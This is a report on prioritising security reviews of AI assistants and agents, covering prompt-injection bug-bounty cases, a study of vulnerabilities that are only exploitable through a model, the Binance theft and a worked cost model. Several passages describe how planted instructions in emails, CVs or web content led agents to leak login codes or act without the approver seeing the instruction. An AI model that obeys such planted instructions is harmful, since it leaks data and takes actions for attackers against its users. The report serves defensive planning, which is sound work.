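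A tester who tried one hostile prompt at a time would probably miss the first of these, because the planted instruction does nothing until the code arrives.

Asking an employee to approve the agent's actions may help less than expected. An email can contain both a formatted version and a plain-text version. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe a message in which the employee sees an ordinary password request in the formatted version, while the agent reads an attacker's instruction in the plain-text version. The employee then approves an action without seeing the instruction that prompted it.

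The write-up doesn't break down the $50,000 by technique, so the total doesn't show how much companies will pay for flaws in model behaviour. The write-up also doesn't give the number of chatbots that resisted. Intigriti has a commercial interest in showing that bug bounties work. At least one report apparently led to no repair. In one of De Ceukelaire's tests, a hidden instruction made the assistant in Google's Chrome browser leak a login code, and Chrome's vulnerability programme marked the report "Won't Fix".

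### How often an attacker needs the model

Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, tried to separate flaws that an attacker can exploit only through a model from other flaws in the same kind of software. They collected 2,888 vulnerability records for 230 open-source components listed on huntr, a bug bounty platform for AI software. Five security researchers then traced how an attacker would exploit each flaw.

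Ma and colleagues judged that 2,772 of the records had nothing to do with language models. Of the remaining 116, the model was a necessary step in 41 (35%). The true share could be somewhat higher, because they left doubtful cases out of the 41. The 35% is fairly close to the share in Shifat and colleagues' sample, where about 29 of 100 advisories had a label for an attack through the model's behaviour.

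Just over half of the 41 flaws have a critical rating, a larger share than among the other 75. The paper gives the difference as 15.5% in its abstract and 28.8% in a later section, so its size is unclear. In 20 of the 41 cases, the software ran code or a formula that the model had written, and in another seven it ran a database query from the model. An attacker who can influence what the model writes is then very close to running commands on the server, which probably explains many of the high ratings.

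These flaws also seem hard to repair. Ma and colleagues tested 20 combinations of AI model and repair program on them, and 16 fixed none of the flaws in at least one category. On average, 72.3% of the patches passed either the security tests or the functionality tests, but not both. Security and functionality often conflict in these products. For example, if an application exists to run calculations that a model writes, a developer can't make it safe by blocking those calculations.

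Still, the researchers had a working repair for every flaw to compare with the patches, and every repair was a change to ordinary code. This is partly a result of the sample, because a flaw that only retraining could fix would rarely be recorded in a database of software packages. But it means that programmers can sometimes stop an attack by changing ordinary code, even when the attack has to go through the model.

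### The Binance theft

In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, begins by saying that they used an internal AI tool to take control of the exchange's wallets. The sequence of events in the same article gives the tool a smaller part:

1. In June, an engineer on the wallet team downloaded an infected developer tool. Binance replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who the engineer's colleagues were.
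2. In September, a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, went through several rounds of interviews with a company that did not exist. The last step was a coding test that contained malware.
3. On 20 October, the attackers used the second engineer's computer, together with an internal AI tool, to gain control of the systems of two wallet developers.
4. On 29 October, they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that signs wallet transactions. Within four minutes, they had emptied five wallets of 233 million units of the currency XRP, and they then moved on to other currencies.

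The AI tool helped the attackers move from one employee's computer to two others. The theft, nine days later, depended on stolen credentials.

How the attackers misused the tool is not public. Binance's statement, quoted in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026), mentions only "compromised internal AI tooling". The attackers may have used prompt injection. They may have used the tool normally, under the engineer's login, and found that it could reach colleagues' machines. Or they may have swapped it for a malicious copy, since Greig reports that their access let them replace legitimate tools. Only prompt injection would be a failure of model behaviour, so this case does not show that attackers are now manipulating models.

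Ori Segal, who heads a company that sells a system for spotting suspicious activity in video calls, told The Jerusalem Post that the AI tool was the only new element (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*). The other steps included a fake recruiter, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software, and Segal said that "none of it required a model". The attackers already controlled an engineer's computer and had been at work for months, so they might well have reached the other two developers without the tool.

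Better control of access would probably have reduced the loss. Greig reports that Binance lost time because it had to work out during the theft how to revoke access. The thieves were still taking money nearly four hours after they started, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026). All of this comes from Binance's own initial report, which an outside security company is now reviewing.

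### Do real attackers bother with models?

In 2023, Apruzzese and colleagues argued that real attackers rarely use the sophisticated attacks on models that researchers study. Phishing, stolen passwords and compromised suppliers are cheaper and more reliable. The Binance theft and the theft of Drift's tokens both fit this view closely.

The argument predates most of today's agents, but Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) still accept it in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, a paper on how to report security incidents involving agents. They write that documented incidents are few compared with the amount of academic research, and that attackers have not yet used sophisticated attacks against models on a large scale. They also think such attacks deserve attention now, because an agent's freedom to act could make the damage much greater.

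This confirmation is weaker than it may seem. The paper drew on 23 experts, who did not necessarily endorse every section. It cites the 2023 study and another from 2024 for its claim about attackers' preferences, and provides no new count of attacks. Incident records also miss attacks that nobody noticed, and a successful prompt injection may leave little trace except a normal-looking request from an authorised assistant.

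The claim is also limited to attacks *optimised* against a particular model, which can require expertise and a lot of computing. Most prompt injections, such as an email telling a chatbot what to do with the next message, require neither. If attackers choose the easiest method, which was once a reason to think attacks on models unlikely, we should now expect more prompt injection wherever an agent reads strangers' messages and can do something valuable. De Ceukelaire's bounties suggest that some products have already reached that point, though De Ceukelaire is a skilled researcher whom companies were paying to look.

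### Does the division hold for agents?

The table below gives a judgement, based on the published accounts, of whether one repair would have prevented the harm in each case. The second column is for a hypothetical model that never followed an attacker's instructions.

| Case | Would a perfectly obedient model have been enough? | Would a repair to the surrounding software have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
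| Hidden line in a CV | Yes | Only if the software removed all hidden text, and a visible line might still work |
| EchoLeak | Yes | Yes, if Copilot's answers could not send data out automatically |
| Chatbot that trusts the "From" line | No, the request seemed to come from the customer | Yes, a proper check of the sender |
| Victim's address inside a comment | No | Yes, encoding the address |
| Stolen login code | Probably, if the model also recognised that the sender was not X | Yes, if the agent could not contact unknown servers |
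| Forged approval | Not reliably, since the approval looked genuine | Yes, if approvals came from a record that customers could not write to |
| Lockdown Mode | Probably, although the setting exists in case the model fails | Yes |
| Binance | Unknown, and probably not | Probably, if stolen credentials alone could not authorise large transfers |

In nearly every row, a repair to the surrounding software would have been enough. That judgement is partly hindsight, because it relies on knowing how the data got out. Before an attack, a company may have dozens of tools and connections to check, and a model that always ignored strangers' instructions would protect many of them at once. Nobody can supply such a model, whereas a programmer can encode an email address in an afternoon. Making a model more resistant is still worthwhile, because each improvement reduces the number of attacks that reach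 the other defences.

The table also shows that the way in is often different from the place to fix it. For agents, dividing the model from the infrastructure therefore works fairly well for assigning repairs but badly for planning tests. In the case of the stolen login code, a team testing only the model would see a polite request about future emails, while a team testing only the infrastructure would see an agent with permission to read its inbox and fetch web pages. Neither team would necessarily report the danger, because it comes from the combination.

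Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, similarly object that earlier research too often treats the model as the final target, when an attacker may be using it to carry an old web attack to another part of the product. They match each of OWASP's ten risks for language model applications with related conventional weaknesses. Only misinformation has no counterpart in the CWE catalogue.

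That scheme groups prompt injection with SQL injection and cross-site scripting, the comparison that David C calls dangerous. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Singh and colleagues compare how the attacks work and what they can do, while David C compares how well developers can prevent them. A reviewer who adopts the grouping should remember that SQL injection and cross-site scripting have dependable fixes and prompt injection does not.

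Agents are also hard to review before release because they choose their tools and sources as they work. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the conditions behind an incident may therefore never have existed during testing. They want incident reports to include what the agent read from and wrote to its memory, which tools it used, and which other agents it gave work to. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep certain logs for at least six months, but an attacker can plant instructions in an agent's memory gradually, and the record of the first instruction may be gone by the time anyone notices.

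## How should a review divide its time?

Reviewers should spend each hour where it will prevent the most damage. The possible damage depends more on what a fooled model is allowed to read and do than on how easily someone can fool it. The main guides to AI security help reviewers choose what to check, but not how much time to spend on each part.

### What the guides cover

Several guides leave ordinary security to other publications. The OWASP AI Exchange covers only threats to AI-specific assets, such as training data, system prompts and the model, and refers readers elsewhere for everything else, including how to protect a user database. Google's primer, part of its Secure AI Framework (SAIF), assumes that access control and network security are in place and does not discuss them. NIST is writing "overlays" that adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI. Its outline for predictive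 AI, such as credit scoring, assumes that the organisation already has the standard controls for a moderate-impact system (NIST, 2026). NIST plans similar overlays for language-model assistants and agents.

This avoids repeating decades of advice. But a hurried team at the furniture shop could follow such a guide fully and still launch an order API with no authorisation check. Google does include one risk for ordinary web flaws, called "insecure integrated system". It considers this risk potentially severe in AI applications because a prompt can be much longer than a typical web query and may contain emails or code.

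OWASP AI Exchange's *General controls* advises a company to add AI to its existing secure development practices, because AI doesn't need a separate framework. Most of the controls are familiar unless the company trains its own model.

RAND's *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) covers both the model and the systems around it, and recommends controls based on the user's answers about a system. A table in RAND's *Operate* matches 23 controls for AI in a company's internal products with the threats they reduce. Seventeen reduce at least one of OWASP's ordinary API risks, such as broken authentication, and all 23 reduce at least one threat from the lists for AI. For example, restricting a model's access to internal services protects against both server-side request forgery and excessive agency. Classifying the time spent on that control as work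 on the model or as work on the infrastructure would be arbitrary.

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) also covers both the model and the systems around it. Some entries, such as goal hijacking and rogue agents, start with the model's behaviour. Others, such as identity and privilege abuse, supply chain flaws and insecure messages between agents, are largely work for conventional security staff. The document presents the list as a response to real incidents but names an example for only six of the ten entries. It gives none for identity and privilege abuse, although the theft of Drift's tokens would have fitted.

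The UK government's code of practice for the cyber security of AI has 13 principles. One is to secure the infrastructure, and others, such as staff training, threat modelling, testing and updates, apply to both the model and everything around it. The code reorganises earlier guidelines from the UK and US cyber agencies. According to the OWASP AI Exchange, most of what it adds concerns the period after release, such as communicating with users and disposing of data and models.

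Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to change their use, output or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. This includes ordinary software flaws, but the attacks the article names, such as data poisoning and inputs designed to mislead a model, are specific to AI. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A tool that ranks job applicants would have to comply, but the furniture shop's assistant probably would not.

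A company that lets the law set the scope of its review may miss risks to its own business. The OWASP AI Exchange points out that the AI Act does not deal with protecting company secrets. At the furniture shop, a review based only on the Act could leave out the supplier prices in the assistant's document index.

### How the guides rank the work

The guides also differ in whether they set priorities:

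- The OWASP AI Exchange ranks threats by their likelihood and impact in the reader's own system. It advises starting with the highest risks and with cheap, quick fixes.
- RAND orders its controls by how much risk they could reduce.
- NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile recommends priorities for each item in its general cybersecurity framework, according to Tevora's *AI Meets NIST CSF 2.0*, an article by a consultancy.
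- OWASP numbers the risks in its lists for language-model applications and for agents from 1 to 10.
- Google's primer and the UK code follow the life of a system and do not rank anything.
- The AI Act requires measures that suit the risk, but leaves their order to the company.

OWASP's list for language-model applications is based on the most data. For the August 2026 edition, OWASP combined incidents from public vulnerability databases with a vote of practitioners, which counted for three-quarters of the result. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an account of the list by the security vendor Invicti, reports 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify.

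Prompt injection came first in OWASP's ranking, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. On incidents alone, prompt injection would not have made the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's explanation is that companies work hard to prevent it, so few successful attacks reach a public database. That is plausible, but these databases also tend to omit attacks on rented models. Misinformation finished seventh, ranking near the top on incidents but near the bottom in the vote.

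Neither the vote nor the incident count measures what another hour of testing would achieve. If prompt injection causes few incidents because companies already defend against it, they should keep those defences, but the next hour of testing may do more good elsewhere.

A general ranking also can't reflect the risks of a particular product. An assistant that only answers questions about a returns policy has almost no agency to abuse, yet excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in OWASP's ranking. In the announcement (OWASP, 2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity called it the risk on which expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly.

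RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* ranks its controls by a weighted sum of the threats they address, drawn from lists by OWASP and BIML, a machine-learning security institute. This favours controls that address many threats. In the table for internal products, regular auditing of how people use the model addresses 19 threats, while restricting access to authorised users addresses five. But auditing often detects an attack only after it has begun, while an access check can stop it outright. The weights may partly correct for this, and RAND offers the order only as a starting point. The table also uses an early edition of OWASP's list, in which model theft still had its own entry.

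### A worked example

TAG (2026), an analyst firm, suggests that companies might divide spending between AI security and identity security differently if they quantified the risks. In 2024 and 2025, it saw larger companies set up AI committees and pilots that produced "good demos, but lukewarm risk reduction". This is TAG's impression rather than a measurement, but a company can easily try to calculate its own risks.

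All the numbers in this example are invented. The value of reviewing a component is the loss that the review should prevent, on average, over a year:

Value = chance of a serious flaw × chance that someone exploits it × loss × share of the risk that the review removes

| Component | Serious flaw | Exploited | Loss | Share removed | Value of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admin pages and API | 0.3 | 0.2 | $5 million | 0.8 | $240,000 |
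| Chatbot without tools | 0.9 | 0.3 | $0.2 million | 0.4 | $21,600 |
| Chatbot with access worth $5 million | 0.9 | 0.3 | $5 million | 0.4 | $540,000 |

The chatbot without tools very probably has a flaw, since no defence stops every prompt injection, but someone who fools it gains little. Reviewing the admin pages and API is worth 11 times as much as reviewing the chatbot. The last row shows the same chatbot after developers connect it to the customer database. It is no easier to fool, but reviewing it is now worth 25 times as much as before, and more than twice as much as reviewing the admin pages and API. The chatbot becomes the more valuable of the two to review once its access is worth about $2.2 million.

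Attention should therefore follow what the model is allowed to do. Microsoft's red team similarly advises starting from a system's possible impact. Reviewers can give the chatbot more attention by examining its permissions instead of testing more hostile prompts. Before any review, the expected loss from the connected chatbot is 0.9 × 0.3 × $5 million, or $1.35 million. If the shop makes the order lookup run with each customer's own permissions, and the most an attacker can gain falls back to $0.2 million, the expected loss drops to $54,000. A programmer needs no knowledge of AI to make this change, which reduces the expected loss by nearly $1.3 million, more than twice the $540,000 reduction from the review.

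The loss should also include bad decisions people make because of the model's output, such as hiring the wrong candidate based on a CV-scoring tool.

These values are for a whole review of each component. To divide a fixed number of hours, the shop needs to know what each extra block of time is worth. Suppose every ten hours on the admin pages and API removes half of the remaining risk, and every ten hours on the chatbot removes a fifth. (At these rates, about 23 hours on each would remove the 0.8 and 0.4 in the first table.)

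| Block of ten hours | Admin pages and API | Chatbot without tools | Chatbot with access worth $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $150,000 | $10,800 | $270,000 |
| Second | $75,000 | $8,600 | $216,000 |
| Third | $37,500 | $6,900 | $172,800 |
| Fourth | $18,800 | $5,500 | $138,200 |
| Fifth | $9,400 | $4,400 | $110,600 |

With 60 hours, the shop should spend each block of time where it removes the most risk. If the chatbot has no tools, the admin pages and API get 50 hours and the chatbot gets 10. If the chatbot has access worth $5 million, it gets 50 hours and the admin pages and API get 10. Both components always get some time, because the first hours spent on each remove more risk than later ones.

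### How far to trust the inputs

There is more data on the chance of a serious flaw than on any other input, but published rates depend heavily on what researchers counted and which products they tested.

The chance of exploitation is much harder to estimate. The OWASP AI Exchange suggests considering an attacker's access, motive, skills and budget, the risk of getting caught, and the number of possible attackers. These factors help a reviewer judge which of two components is more likely to be attacked, but they don't give a numerical probability. The chance is sometimes close to zero. If a company worries only about leaks, and its agent has no way to send data to an attacker, the Exchange regards indirect prompt injection as a theoretical threat that needs no treatment. A reviewer should check that no such route exists, because even loading an image can send data out.

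Estimates of the loss can differ enormously depending on whether they include all the records an intruder could reach, as Carroll and Curry's did for McHire, or only those the intruder opened, as Paradox's did.

The shares of 0.8 and 0.4 are close to Cobalt's 2026 fix rates for API flaws and AI flaws, which cover only the flaws that testers found. Timing also matters, because a flaw found just before launch may get only a temporary filter. Google warns that a complex change to a model can take weeks or months.

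These inputs are weak, so it helps to check how wrong they can be before the ranking changes. For the chatbot without tools, the ranking would reverse only if one input were wrong by a factor of 11, or if three inputs were each wrong by a factor of about 2.2, all in the same direction. For the chatbot with access worth $5 million, a single error by a factor of 2.25 would reverse it. The shop can be fairly confident in the first ranking, but should treat the second as a tie and review both components properly.

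### What automated attacks change

In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported that AI-assisted attacks were faster and cheaper but not novel. If so, reviewers can keep looking for the same flaws, but each flaw is more likely to attract an attacker. A small company that was once not worth an intruder's time may now be worth attacking if the attempt costs only a few dollars. The agent that broke into Lilli used only $20 in model time.

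As an extreme case, suppose automation makes it certain that someone will exploit any serious flaw. In the example, the value of reviewing the admin pages and API rises from $240,000 to $1.2 million. For the chatbot with access worth $5 million, it rises from $540,000 to $1.8 million. For the chatbot without tools, it reaches only $72,000. The admin pages and API gain the most in proportion because their chance of exploitation was originally lower.

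Automation may also help more with some flaws than others. A program can confirm by itself that an endpoint returns customer records without a login, but it has more trouble judging whether a chatbot's odd answer is useful to an attacker. Ordinary flaws will therefore probably see the larger rise, although an agent's tools can give an attacker equally clear results, such as a refund.

The example leaves out the loss from unbounded consumption, in which an attacker can, with little effort, run up the cost of a model or make it unavailable. This risk rose from tenth to sixth in OWASP's 2026 list. RAND's controls include a limit on the number of requests from each source. According to Invicti, such limits are no longer enough on their own, because a single crafted request can trigger a very large amount of computation. OWASP also calls for spending caps and for limits that account for the number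 of tokens the model processes.

Defenders can use automated tools too, but a test costs them more than the $20, which excludes the testing company's fee, the staff time to confirm the findings, and the repairs. ProjectDiscovery's survey suggests that confirming findings is already a bottleneck.

Tools will probably save the most time on routine infrastructure checks. A tool could call every endpoint without logging in, and the shop's reviewers could spend the time saved on questions such as who can edit the system prompt. The OWASP AI Exchange describes methods for testing agents as still evolving, so people will have to do more of that testing themselves.

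### Small teams and scarce specialists

A company with two developers can't review everything and may not have time to estimate four numbers for each component. At a minimum, the OWASP AI Exchange recommends listing the company's current and planned uses of AI, then identifying the threats, the controls and the person responsible for each. Removing an AI feature that the product doesn't need is also an easy way to remove the risk.

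A small company that rents its model may be able to rely on the supplier for some of the testing. The Exchange advises customers to look for the supplier's test results before commissioning their own tests. Nobody else is likely to test the company's API, so a small team has good reason to spend its first hours on its own endpoints and permissions. The team still has to test the model with the company's documents and tools, because the supplier's results won't cover them.

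A company should budget its AI specialists' hours separately from everyone else's. The Exchange reports a general lack of expertise in AI security and notes that most AI-specific controls require deep knowledge of AI. At the furniture shop, a web tester can check whether the order lookup enforces each customer's permissions. If the AI specialist does that instead, the shop may have nobody left to test what malicious instructions in a product review can make the assistant do.

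### The bottom of the list

Any fixed order of priorities encourages people to neglect whatever comes last. Improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth in OWASP's 2026 list, so a team that works down the list and runs out of time will skip it. Yet in Cobalt's 2026 data, testers found this flaw more than twice as often as excessive agency, which ranks third. Invicti attributes the fall to other risks becoming more urgent, not to a decline in this one. The list is also deliberately incomplete. The OWASP AI Exchange notes that the list doesn't cover leaks of the prompts that users type.

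One remedy is to give every component a few hours before ranking the rest of the work. In the example, the first ten hours on the chatbot without tools were worth slightly more than hours 41 to 50 on the admin pages and API. Another is to start each review with whatever the last one skipped. If the furniture shop skips its admin page in March to spend the time on the assistant, it should start with the admin page in the next review, even if the assistant still ranks higher in the estimates.
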